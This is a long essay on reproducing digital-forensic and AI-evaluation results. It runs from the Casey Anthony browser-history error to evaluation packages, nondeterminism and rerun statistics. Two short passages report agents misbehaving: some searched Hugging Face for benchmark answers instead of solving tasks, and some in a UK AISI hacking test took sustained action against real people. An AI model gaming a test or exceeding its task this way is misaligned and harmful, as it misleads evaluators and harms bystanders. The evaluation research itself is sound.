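Digital Detective's *Digital Evidence Discrepancies* reports that Craig Wilson, the developer of NetAnalysis, obtained the history file after the trial and decoded the relevant entries by hand. This version of Firefox stored a visit count only for pages with two or more visits. The entry for the chloroform page had no count, and its first and last visits had the same time, 15:16:34 on 21 March 2008. The entry for MySpace's home page had a count of 84 and a last visit at 15:16:13. CacheBack's report gave the chloroform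 page MySpace's visit count and last-visit time. According to testimony at the trial, CacheBack had not recovered the MySpace entry.

Wilson sold a rival product, so he had an interest in the outcome. But he explained each step of the decoding, and Bradley later accepted the same figure. Global News' *Computer expert in Casey Anthony trial backs off allegations* reported that a redesigned version of Bradley's software confirmed the single visit.

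NetAnalysis reported the chloroform page correctly but, like CacheBack, missed some of the file's entries. Wilson counted 9,075 entries by hand. During the investigation, CacheBack recovered 8,557 and NetAnalysis recovered 320 more than CacheBack, which was still nearly 200 short of Wilson's count. If one of those missing entries had been important, comparing the two programs might not have revealed it.

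The earlier analysis was the correct one. According to Bradley's account in Forensic Focus' *Computer Evidence in the Casey Anthony Trial*, the NetAnalysis report dates from August 2008 and the CacheBack report from December 2009. Wilson explains that the examiner wanted to see local times, but the version of NetAnalysis then in use could not adjust for daylight saving, so the examiner tried CacheBack. It could not recover any records from the file until Bradley had worked on the program over a few nights.

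The sheriff's office now had two analyses of the same file, but the second was done to get the times in a more convenient form. The conflict between the visit counts came out in court about 18 months later, when the defence introduced the NetAnalysis report while questioning the lead examiner. Anyone who had compared the two reports in 2009 could have seen it. A history file with a known number of visits would also have been a better test of Bradley's new code than the evidence in a murder case.

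The correction then took longer than it should have. ABA Journal's *Casey Anthony Prosecutors Defend Their Ethics, Cite Misdirected Email on Software Issues* gives the prosecutors' version. Bradley contacted them on 23 June and recommended the NetAnalysis result, and on 27 June they and the lead defence lawyer, Jose Baez, agreed that there had been one visit. Bradley sent further information to the wrong email address, and it reached the prosecutors only on the evening of 4 July. They prepared a formal notice for the defence the next day, but the jury returned its verdict first and acquitted Anthony of murder. The prosecutors denied withholding anything and pointed out that Baez had used the discrepancy in his closing argument.

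An outsider later exposed a different kind of error. The investigators' timeline for one day in June 2008 left out 1,247 actions in Firefox because it relied on records from Internet Explorer, the local news site ClickOrlando reported. One was a search for "fool-proof suffication", though who typed it remains in dispute. Baez had mentioned the search in a book about the case, which prompted a Phoenix lawyer to obtain the browser histories through a public records request. A computer expert then found the search in them, according to ABA Journal's *Cops in Casey Anthony Case Missed Internet Search for 'Fool-Proof Suffication'*.

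### Experiments and case evidence

To interpret the Anthony history file, an examiner has to know how Firefox records visits. Anyone with an old copy of the browser can find out by opening one page once and another several times, then reading the file Firefox writes. Because this experiment tests how the software behaves, the result applies to other computers with the same version. A single well-documented experiment can therefore help in many cases, and repeating it doesn't require access to private data.

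The examiner also has to establish what was in this particular file. Only someone with a copy of the evidence can check that, and the answer is useful only in that case. That person needs to know exactly what the first examiner did. *DEX*, a paper from a DFRWS conference, proposed a standard way to record this. A DEX description lists the tools and steps that led from the raw disk image to a piece of evidence. Another tool with the same functions can then reproduce that evidence, and an examiner can see where two investigations of the same data differ.

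A general experiment might have caught the CacheBack error before the trial. If a tester had made a history file with 84 visits to one page and one visit to another, the program might have mixed them up there too. But the recovered file was probably incomplete. Wilson found 15 entries with no web address, and he regards missing data as a strong indicator that a file is not intact. A program can read a complete test file correctly and still fail on a damaged one, so the evidence would have needed a second look even if the experiment had succeeded.

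An AI evaluation is more like the Firefox experiment than like the Anthony evidence. A claim that a model solves 77% of a set of tasks is about how the model behaves, and testers can run the tasks again. ADARE and NIST's tool tests are therefore better precedents for AI evaluation than a defence expert's work on one defendant's computer. An inquiry into what an AI system did during a particular incident would be closer to casework, because it would depend on whatever logs had survived.

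### Do courts and shared data catch the errors anyway?

One could argue that the shortage of recorded reruns does little harm, because people have found errors without anyone having to publish an experiment first. Külper and colleagues needed only an existing NIST disk image to discover that a version of Autopsy left out the Recycle Bin. In the Anthony trial, the defence exposed the wrong visit count, and both sides accepted the right one.

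The reply is fair about those errors, but the Anthony defence had unusual advantages. The trial attracted worldwide attention, and the sheriff's office had already produced the report that contradicted the 84 visits. Defendants are often in a much weaker position. *Open forensic science* (Chin, Ribeiro and Rairden, 2019) describes a well-established imbalance between the state's ability to build a forensic case and the defendant's ability to assess it. Defendants have trouble finding an independent expert because forensic scientists have historically had ties to the police and prosecutors. They also have trouble paying for one, and a legal right to re-examine the evidence is of little use if they cannot afford the examination. With some DNA-matching programs, the defence also has to fight for access to the code.

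Chin and colleagues add that judges usually lack the scientific training to question forensic methods and have tended to defer to forensic witnesses. Their article covers forensic science as a whole, and much of its evidence concerns methods such as fingerprint comparison. Digital evidence has one advantage over a fingerprint examiner's judgement, because a second expert can run another program on an identical copy if somebody pays for that expert.

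Lawyers also look for mistakes that hurt their side's case. The defence had reason to attack the count of 84 visits, but not to tell the police that they had overlooked 1,247 browser actions, one of them potentially incriminating. A records request made that omission public after the trial, when it could no longer affect the verdict.

Nobody can estimate what share of errors courts catch from the caught errors alone, because the rest never come to light. Estimating that share requires evidence with known answers, as in the NIST study. More than half of the participants in that study got the Wi-Fi question wrong, and more than half got the question about the deleted search term wrong. On questions this hard, a defendant who managed to hire a second examiner could easily get a second wrong answer.

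## Packaging an AI evaluation so that others can run it

An AI evaluation is already software, so it should be easier to package than a forensic experiment. The tester seldom has to imitate a person clicking through menus, and most of the programs that a coding test needs are free to copy. Someone who tests a model on open-source Linux programs can usually share the whole environment, without the licensing problem that ADARE has with Windows. A package that others can run is probably the easiest of the six conditions to meet, but testers often fail to meet it because they leave out details that change the score.

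### What belongs in the package

Someone who doubts that a model repaired 385 of 500 program faults can rerun the test only with the model and a package containing the items below. Most of these items have an equivalent in a forensic experiment.

| In the package | What it settles | Forensic equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Which 500 faults, and the code the model starts from | The disk image, or the user actions under study |
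| Container | The operating system files, libraries and data the model works with | The virtual machine's snapshot |
| Tool versions | Which release of each program the model can use | The release of Autopsy or PECmd |
| Prompts | The exact wording of the instructions | The commands in the playbook |
| Scaffold | Which tools the model gets, and what happens after each step | ADARE and its helper program |
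| Sampling settings | How much chance enters the model's choice of words | A tool's settings, such as the time zone |
| Token and time limits | When the scaffold cuts off an attempt | Nothing close |
| Grader | What counts as a repair | The playbook's tests |
| Transcripts | What the model received and did | ADARE's logs and stored results |

A container is a set of files and programs that runs in isolation on another computer, like a virtual machine but lighter. A model processes and generates text in tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. At each step the model gives every possible next token a probability, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks an unlikely one. At a temperature of zero it picks the most likely token, but its output can still vary between runs.

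Token limits matter much more in an AI evaluation than time limits do in forensics. A forensic tool normally runs until it has read the whole disk. A model stops when it reaches its token limit, perhaps in the middle of its reasoning, and the grader marks the unfinished answer wrong. The score therefore depends partly on how many tokens the tester was willing to pay for.

Another difference is that an ADARE playbook specifies every click, whereas an AI agent (a model that works in a loop with tools) chooses its own steps, and the evaluation is meant to test those choices. Two runs of the same package can reach the same repair through different steps, or one can succeed and the other fail, so even a perfect package does not guarantee the same transcript.

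Governments have begun to advise testers on what to record. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide for outside testers, comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. The group completed it in July 2026, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guide recommends keeping full logs of the tested model and any AI grader, and recording the model version, the company that served the model, the exact code version and all the settings. It also recommends numbering each version of an evaluation, so that readers can tell a bug fix from a change of design. The guide does not cover agents in any depth, though it says many of its practices apply to them.

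### Inspect and Inspect Evals

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote Inspect, a framework for building and running evaluations, and made it open source in May 2024. An Inspect evaluation has a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The dataset lists the tasks and, where there is one, the right answer to each. The solver, which may be a single prompt or an agent with tools, gets a response from the model. The scorer grades the result. If the model has to run commands, Inspect can run them inside a container.

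A tester starts the evaluation with one command that names the model. Inspect sends the requests, handles errors and writes a log of the messages, tool calls, scores and settings. Because the tasks and the scorer are separate, someone who distrusts the grading can replace the scorer without changing the tasks.

Inspect Evals is a collection of ready-made evaluations for this framework. UK AISI says it includes most of the benchmarks (published task sets for comparing models) that frontier developers commonly report. Jay, the collection's head of technology and standards, said in a forum comment that a separate organisation, Arcadia Impact, maintains it under contract to AISI.

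Much of the maintainers' work is getting other people's tests to run. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) lists incomplete or poor documentation of the original method among the main difficulties, because it makes the published results hard to reproduce. When a maintainer has to guess a missing setting, running the new version is closer to a replication than a rerun.

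A shared framework saves some of this effort. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, replaced its own framework with Inspect after a three-month trial. One reason, according to its *Apollo Is Adopting Inspect* (2024), was that moving tests into its partners' frameworks had been "quite painful". Hugging Face, a website where people share models and data, has since introduced a feature called Community Evals. It lets the owners of a benchmark specify the test in a file based on Inspect's format and collects results from across the site, according to InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026).

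### A common format for results

AISI also works with the EvalEval Coalition, a community of researchers who study evaluation. *How UK AISI and EvalEval Are Making Benchmark Results Reproducible* (Ghosh, 2026) presented their joint effort in September. AISI's framework runs tests, and the coalition maintains Every Eval Ever, a format and public database for the results that it launched in February 2026.

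One entry in the EvalEval Coalition's *Every Eval Ever Datastore* reports that xAI's Grok 2 model had an accuracy of about 3.8% on GAIA, a test of general-purpose AI assistants. The entry also identifies Arcadia Impact as the tester, classes it as a third party and gives the version of Inspect as 0.3.87. Anyone who doubts the score therefore knows whom to ask about it and which release of Inspect to install.

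*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes the format. Each record covers one run and lists who produced the result, whether they developed the model, which model they tested, how they accessed it, and which settings they used. It also includes instructions for interpreting the score, because 0.31 would be good on a measure of toxic language, where lower is better, but poor on a coding test. An optional second file holds every prompt, output and tool call. Converters fill in these records automatically from the logs of Inspect and two other widely used frameworks, HELM and the LM Evaluation Harness.

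By May 2026 the database held more than 200,000 results, which had arrived in 31 formats. Nobody can overwrite an accepted record, and contributors make corrections openly. When two testers disagree, both results stay. This matters because scores can depend on the evaluation software. LLaMA 65B, an early open-weight model from Meta, scored 63.7 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with one program and 48.8 with another.

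The database can also spare people some reruns. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* reports an estimate that reproducing the database's results would cost up to $370,000, even without agents, reasoning models or repeated runs, all of which cost far more. But a record only describes a run, so anyone who doubts a result and wants to repeat the run still needs the tasks, the code and the container. The record will also lack any setting that the original tester didn't write down.

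### What testers leave out

Many evaluators do not record their settings where others can find them. Batzner and colleagues found that 98% of the rows in the database do not name the platform that ran the model. A few very large sources dominate that figure, but even when each of the 31 formats counts equally, only 27% of rows name the platform. By the same measure, 23% give the temperature and 23% give the maximum output length.

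In *Evaluation Cards*, a June 2026 paper from the same coalition, Reuel, Chim and colleagues combined this database with descriptions of the benchmarks and models. They checked about 102,000 results for basic settings such as temperature, length limit and prompt template. At least one of these settings was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported a result, the outsiders had filled in 16.6% of the fields and the developers none.

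Reuel and colleagues also found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Among results reported by more than one organisation, 51.9% differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold. The organisations may have used different setups, and the missing settings make it hard to know, so the 51.9% figure is not a failure rate for reruns.

The databases may make reporting look worse than it is, because a developer might have printed the temperature in an appendix that nobody copied into the record. Even so, anyone who doubted the result would have to search for it, and if the result was old, they might have nobody left to ask.

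Batzner and colleagues also tried reruns themselves. They took three models and 14 tests from HELM, a public collection at Stanford University, and compared the new scores with the official ones question by question. Most agreed well, but some differed for reasons that the average score would have hidden:

- On a test of matching product listings from two shops, the official run and the rerun had no questions in common. The recipe was the same, but a change in the data-processing software had altered the order of the rows, so it picked different examples.
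- On a reasoning test, the official outputs of a model called Pythia were blank and scored zero. In the rerun the model did answer, and got low scores that were above zero.
- On a test of factual recall, about 92% of the scores agreed, which fits the element of chance in the model's answers.

The first case is a good reason to ship the actual questions instead of instructions for selecting them. The second suggests that the error was in the published result, which nobody could have known from the zeros alone. This team came mostly from outside Stanford, so AI testers already have a published rerun done largely by other people, which ADARE lacks.

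Even the name of a measure can be ambiguous. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. To calculate it, a tester divides the model's total prediction error by the length of the text and takes the exponential. Some programs measure length in tokens and others in words. With the same total error on the same text, Llama-2-7B had a perplexity of 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word. Someone who compared the two might conclude that the model had become much worse.

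### Prompts and scaffolds

Some missing details matter more than others. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared four public programs that run GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. The programs used different prompts, and their default temperatures ranged from 0 to 1. Epoch concluded that "everyone is doing their own thing" even with a simple test. But when it tried different prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and chance could explain that spread with so few questions. Developers' own scores on this test also match those from independent runs.

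Agents are much more sensitive to their setup. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 faults in real programs, as in the example of the 385 repairs. Changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points (about 55 tasks) and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15 (about 75 tasks). A second tester using a different scaffold could therefore get 66% where the first got 77%, even if neither made a mistake. The gap may be narrower for the newest models, because both of these date from 2025 and Epoch found that scaffolds make the most difference to weaker models.

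The software that sends requests to the model can also affect the score. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported that scores on tau-bench, a customer-service test, differed by 23 points between its own request format and the one many testers use. A second AI model plays the customer in tau-bench, so the package also has to specify that model.

Testers sometimes fail to run every task in an evaluation. OpenAI ran o3 and o4-mini on 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure problems. If a model solved 77% of those 477, its score on the full set could be anywhere from about 73% to 78%, depending on how many of the other 23 it solved. An outsider who did not know which tasks were missing could not reproduce the calculation.

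### Three institutes test one model

Government institutes from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore encountered some of these problems in autumn 2024, when they ran the same tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They chose the model because its weights were public. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, an account of the exercise by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (the network's former name), explains that they wanted to learn how to test jointly. They weren't looking for new results, so it didn't matter that models already did very well on some of the tests.

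The three teams met weekly and recorded their settings and prompts. They used two frameworks, Inspect and Moonshot. One test was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. All three teams gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples. The model still scored 89.9% in Singapore's run, compared with 94.8% in the UK's and 96.4% in the US's.

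To find out why, the institutes shared their code and logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to differences in how each program extracted the final answer from the model's text and how many tokens the model could use for its reasoning. After they corrected both, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

A methods section would hardly have revealed this, because it would have described the American and Singaporean tests in nearly the same words. A shared package would have prevented the disagreement, but it might have hidden the fault. If all three institutes had started with Singapore's original code, they would probably have agreed on a figure near 90% and had no reason to look further. It helped that they had written their tests separately and could then compare the code line by line.

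The second test, SQuAD2.0, asks questions about short passages, some of which do not contain the answer. The teams deliberately used different prompts.

| Institute | Worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 4 | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| UK | 0 | No | Basic | 73.3 |
| US | 0 | Yes | Detailed | 82.7 |

The scores combine how much of the model's answer was right with how much of the right answer it included. None of these scores needed correcting, since each was a fair result for its own prompt. The American team had spent extra time improving its instructions, which probably accounts for part of its lead, but the three setups differed in too many ways to say how much. The institutes suggested reporting the range of scores across prompts instead of choosing one. They could not compare results on the third test, which covered fourteen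 languages, because only the American institute ran it.

### Checking the transcripts instead

The two faults in the GSM8K test need different fixes. If a program missed a correct answer in the model's text, anyone with the transcript can grade it again. If the model ran out of tokens before it reached an answer, somebody has to run the model again.

An outsider who has the transcripts of an AI evaluation can regrade it without access to the model, just as Craig Wilson could decode the Firefox history in the Casey Anthony case without anyone repeating the searches. This is especially useful when the developer keeps the weights private. The outsider can recalculate the average, apply a stricter grader or look for runs that failed because of a technical fault. Inspect can apply a new scorer to an old log. For program repairs, the outsider also needs the code as the model left it and the container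 in which to test it.

In 2025, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project led by researchers at Princeton University, published transcripts of 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks. The runs cost about $40,000, or a little under two dollars each. Using a language model to search the transcripts, the researchers found agents that had looked for the benchmark's data on Hugging Face instead of solving the task, which a grader that checked only the final answer would have missed.

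The leaderboard also publishes what the runs cost, and Batzner and colleagues used its data to compare two scaffolds on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published papers from their code. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, was cheaper than the benchmark's scaffold with both Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, but it raised the accuracy of one model and lowered that of the other. Outsiders can use published costs to decide whether they can afford a rerun, and an unexpectedly low bill may mean that a rerun stopped early.

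The analysis of an evaluation's transcripts in effect needs a package of its own. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, analysed an evaluation of AI research skills in which the agents produced almost 13 million tokens. That is too much for anyone to read closely, so evaluators use language models to label what the agents were doing. UK AISI's *Transect* (2026), a blog post about the same work, cautions that these labels can be wrong or misleading. Analysts also have considerable freedom in what they ask the labelling model, so two of them could reach different conclusions from the same transcript. Pilditch and colleagues' tool, also called Transect, therefore saves the label definitions in a reusable file and links each label to the passage it is based on.

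Regrading cannot show whether the model would behave the same way if the evaluation were run again. It also depends on the transcripts being complete and genuine. A developer that released only its best runs would pass any regrading, and an outsider might not notice unless the package included the total number of runs.

### Live internet access

If an agent can search the web, the package no longer contains the whole test. Websites change or disappear, search engines return different results, and a command that installs a program's latest version may fetch a new release. ADARE has this problem on a small scale with remote APIs.

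Publishing a benchmark can make this worse, because people may post its questions and answers online, where an agent searching for help can find them. Epoch points out that testers can block such sites but have to keep updating the list, because the web is so large. A rerun a year later could score higher because more answers are online, or lower because someone has blocked a useful site. The network's guide recommends disabling internet access wherever it is not essential. For tests that need the web, a tester could save copies of the pages and let the agent search only those, though the agent might then ask for a page that nobody had saved.

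Safety is another reason to restrict what an agent can access, even if the test becomes less realistic. UK AISI had given agents internet access in a test of hacking ability because a real attacker would have it. In a small number of runs, the agents took sustained action against real people, which was not part of the task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened its controls on internet access and introduced monitoring during runs before it resumed most of its work. Rerunning the older test under the new controls would therefore be a slightly different test.

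### Fixed packages can understate ability

A package that fixes every setting may also make a model look less capable than it is. A prompt that works well for one model can work badly for another, and the SQuAD2.0 results differed by more than nine points between prompts. UK AISI has found that tests with a fixed budget can systematically underestimate what agents can do, especially newer ones. According to its *Optimal stopping* (2026), some frontier evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens. A package's limit could therefore cut off newer models long before they finish, even if it seemed generous a year earlier.

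How serious this is depends on the claim. If a developer says that a model solved 77% of a set of tasks in a particular scaffold, rerunning the fixed package is the right way to check, even if the model might do better in another scaffold. But if the developer says that a model cannot break into a well-defended company network, one failed attempt is weak evidence, and rerunning it with the same prompts and limits adds little. To test that claim, an outsider would have to try to make the model succeed, with better instructions, more tokens or different tools.

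The original package is still useful for this, as long as outsiders can change its parts. If someone replaces the scaffold and the model succeeds, others can see exactly what changed and try it themselves. To avoid fitting the prompts too closely to the test, the network's guide suggests, as a starting point, using 70 to 80% of the tasks to improve the prompts and settings and the remaining 20 to 30% to measure the final score. With 500 tasks, that leaves only 100 to 150 for the final score. Improving the prompts and settings gives the tester a better idea of what the model can do, but having fewer tasks makes the score less precise. The guide also calls for testers to record every change and its effect.

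Epoch recommends a standard scaffold for comparing models and a leading product such as Claude Code for finding out how much a model can do. A developer could publish a score and a package for each setup. If it publishes only the higher score and keeps that scaffold private, outsiders will have to use the standard one. They will probably get a lower score and won't be able to tell whether the difference comes from the private scaffold or from a mistake.

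## When two runs count as the same result

ADARE's tests either pass or fail, but an AI model's score can vary between runs. A model that solves 77% of a set of questions today may solve 75% tomorrow, even if nobody has changed the model, the questions or the grader. Requiring exactly 77% would reject most honest results, but accepting any nearby number could let a wrong one pass. An AI evaluation can therefore meet the second condition only with a statistical rule for how large a difference to attribute to chance, and the right rule depends on where the variation comes from.

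### Why the answers vary

Some of the variation is deliberate. At any temperature above zero, the software picks each token partly at random. A tester who runs the model can repeat the same random choices by fixing the seed, the number that starts the random number generator. But as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, a seed controls only the sampling, and the model's arithmetic can vary too.

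Differences in the arithmetic can change a model's answer even at a temperature of zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a September 2025 test in which researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City".

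The differences start with rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of an addition can change its result. If a program adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but if it subtracts 10²⁰ from itself first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A server processes requests from many users in batches and uses whichever order of addition is fastest for the batch's size, so the same prompt can produce slightly different probabilities when the server is busy. If two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one the model outputs, and everything after it may change as well.

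Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant routines to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these "batch-invariant" routines, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the software ran more slowly. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the normal software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds after some improvement.

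Within two weeks, the developers of SGLang, a program for running models, had built on this work to offer a deterministic mode, described in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). A rival program, vLLM, has a similar mode. A year later, *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested two configurations of each program on small models. Three of the four configurations gave identical numbers in every comparison with Llama3.1-8B, but all four showed mismatches in every kind of test with Gemma3-4B. Besides varying the batch size, a server may split a long prompt into pieces or reuse work from an earlier request.

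Qin and colleagues then built an engine, also called Vosti, with a computer-checked proof that such choices cannot affect the output. Its results matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. The test was stricter than most people rerunning an experiment need, because it compared the raw numbers behind each token, and tiny differences in those numbers often leave the text unchanged. The speed penalty is also shrinking. *CoRun* (2026) controls the size of each batch instead of replacing the routines, and processed 15 to 324% more than batch-invariant software in the same time.

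An outsider with the weights, the same type of processor and the same software may therefore be able to reproduce an answer word for word. An outsider with only an API depends on the host to turn on a deterministic mode. Hosts have little reason to do so, because determinism can reduce output. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a test in which one request that needed determinism cut the output of its whole batch by 56%.

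### Why not remove the randomness?

An exact match would be good evidence that the developer's output came from that model. It would not show whether the output was typical, because a deterministic rerun would also reproduce a lucky result.

Lowering the temperature can also change the ability under test. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three open-weight models on the 500 program faults of SWE-bench Verified, using two scaffolds and two temperatures and running each combination ten times. With one scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved an average of 31.4% of the faults at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero. The scores varied at least as much at zero as at the recommended temperature. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) advises testers not to change the temperature unless they want to study the model at the new setting.

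Agents have more chances to diverge than models that answer a single question. Bjarnason and colleagues found that two runs on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then tried different solutions. Across twelve combinations of model, scaffold and temperature, the best and worst of ten runs scored 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart.

The grader can also cause scores to vary. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) repeated a 95-task test of tool use 23 times and got scores from 57.9% to 76.8%. In that test, a language model writes new grading criteria for every run and then applies them, so two runs may judge the same task by different standards. In *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), an AI grader changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items even at a temperature of zero. Someone rerunning a test can separate the grader's variation from differences between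 transcripts by grading one set of transcripts several times.

### Two formulas for chance

Suppose a model's true score is 77% on a test of 198 questions, the size of GPQA-Diamond. Miller treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger pool of similar ones. The standard error, a measure of how far the score on the sample typically falls from the score on the whole pool, is then

√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.77 × 0.23 / 198) ≈ 0.030,

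or about 3 points. About 95% of results fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true score, which here means between 71% and 83%.

This formula is right for someone who wants to know how the model would do on new questions. A rerun uses the same 198 questions, however, so if they happen to be easy, they are easy both times. Only the questions that the model answers inconsistently can move the score. If the model gets question i right with probability pᵢ, the standard deviation of one run's score is

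√(sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) / n.

A question that the model always gets right (pᵢ = 1) or always gets wrong (pᵢ = 0) adds nothing to the sum.

Suppose the model always gets 138 of 198 questions right, always gets 30 wrong, and gets the other 30 right half the time. Its average score is 153, or about 77%. Each inconsistent question adds 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to the variance of the score, for a total of 7.5. The standard deviation of one run's score is therefore √7.5, or about 2.7 questions (1.4 percentage points). Because both runs vary, the standard deviation of the gap between them is √2 times as large, or about 2 points.

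Suppose a developer reports 80% and a rerunner gets 74%, a gap of 6 points, or 12 questions. The table shows how often chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in either direction.

| What the two scores come from | Standard deviation of the gap | Chance of a gap of 12 questions or more |
|---|---|---|
| The same 198 questions, 30 of them inconsistent | 2.0 points | about 0.3% |
| The same 198 questions, 70 of them inconsistent | 3.0 points | about 5% |
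| Two different sets of 198 questions | 4.2 points | about 17% |

A 6-point gap between two runs is unsurprising if they used different sets of questions. But if they used the same questions and only 30 were inconsistent, the rerunner should look for a cause other than chance, such as a different prompt or a fault in the grader. A rerunner who used the new-question formula for an exact rerun would wrongly dismiss the gap as chance.

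NIST's *New Report*, which introduced the agency's February 2026 guide to statistical models for AI evaluation, draws the same distinction. It uses "benchmark accuracy" for performance on a fixed set of questions and "generalized accuracy" for performance on the broader population of similar questions. It warns that the usual formula makes the margin of error for benchmark accuracy too wide. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that most people who read a score care about the underlying ability, and for them the variation between questions has to count. Someone rerunning the evaluation only to check the developer's number can leave that variation out.

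### How consistent are real models?

The invented model answers 168 of its 198 questions (about 85%) consistently, and some real models come close. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), which tests whether models can operate particle physics software, ran ten models five times each. In 82.5% of the model-task pairs, the model passed all five runs or failed all five.

Agents can be much less consistent. Bjarnason and colleagues found that, in one scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 52.9% of the program faults at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% all five times, so its results were inconsistent on more than a third of them. Across all their tests, the standard deviation of a single run was between 0.7 and 1.8 points. If the standard deviation were 1.5 points for the model that repaired 385 of 500 faults, two honestly reported runs could easily differ by 4 points, or about 20 faults.

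More capable models still reach different conclusions across identical runs. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) gave AI agents simulated financial data and asked for a yes-or-no conclusion, with three identical runs per data set. For three recent models, all three runs agreed on 70 to 85% of the data sets. For Qwen3-32B, an older and smaller model, they agreed on 45% of the data sets with no real pattern and 15% of those with a weak one.

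Epoch AI found that gpt-oss scored between 74% and 80% on GPQA-Diamond, a wider range than the invented case would suggest for a few runs. Scores varied by about as much even when Epoch kept the implementation the same. One possibility is that gpt-oss is inconsistent on many questions. About 70 of the 198 would have to be coin flips for a 6-point gap between two single runs to be at the edge of what chance often produces. Epoch may also have done many runs, which would widen the range because the highest and lowest of thirty scores will be further apart than two picked at random. Epoch does not give the number of runs. Without that number or the question-by-question results, its 6 points should not become a general tolerance for GPQA-Diamond, because a more consistent model could have a real fault and still fall within it.

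### What to settle before the rerun

A rerunner who decides what counts as a match after seeing the scores can make almost any two runs agree or disagree. In its guide for outside testers, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science regards preregistration as best practice, which means agreeing on the experiments, and even drafting the report, before starting work with the model. The Network also calls for several attempts at each question and a margin of error on each result. The guide doesn't cover how to interpret results, so rerunners have to set their own tolerance for differences between runs.

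They first need to decide how many runs to do. Averaging over K runs divides the standard deviation by √K, so four runs halve it. Testers usually run a benchmark like GPQA-Diamond between 8 and 32 times, according to Epoch AI. But if the developer published a single run, the rerunner cannot reduce the random error in that run by doing more of their own. In the invented case, the 95% margin for the gap is 3.8 points when each side does one run. It falls to 2.9 points if the rerunner does eight, and cannot fall below 2.7 however many the rerunner does. The margin could narrow much more if the developer published several runs.

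More runs help much less with claims about new questions. Zhou and Wen (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, tested 16 models on 99 programming problems and found that endless repetition would narrow the margin of error by 14% for the median model and 23% at most. They still recommend two or three runs, because a single run cannot show how inconsistent the model is.

Some safety scores clearly need more than one run. In *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026), the score from one run of a safety audit typically differed by 8.3 points, on a 100-point scale, from the average of ten runs. With nine runs, the difference was 0.9 points, but this makes nine runs look more reliable than they were, because they were among the ten in the average.

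The tolerance should come from measured variation. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) set its tolerance without that, requiring in advance that a replay of 100 requests to an AI judge give the same ranking at least 99% of the time. The test failed the next day, when only 78 matched. Later measurements found agreement of about 80% both within a day and between days, so the 99% threshold was out of reach from the start, and the failure did not show that the model had changed overnight.

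Two results should count as the same only if the whole margin of error for the gap between them fits inside the largest gap that would not matter to the people relying on the score, say 5 points. The lack of a statistically significant difference is not enough. Significant differences are harder to find with fewer questions and runs, so careless reruns would pass more easily. If the gap in the invented case is 2 points, then with one run on each side the true gap could be anywhere from about −2 to 6 points, and the rerun is inconclusive. With four runs on each side, the range narrows to about 0 to 4 points, and the results agree for practical purposes.

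Errors and timeouts need a rule as well. When Epoch AI compared companies that host open-weight models, some returned empty or cut-off answers, refused requests because of rate limits or took longer than ten minutes. Epoch retried each failed request up to three times and marked it wrong if it still failed. For its regular benchmark results, Epoch normally makes sure no errors remain before it reports a score. Both policies are defensible, but they can give different scores. If 6 of the 198 requests fail and the model would have answered 77% of them correctly, marking them all wrong lowers the score by 2.3 points, which is more than the standard deviation of a run in the invented case.

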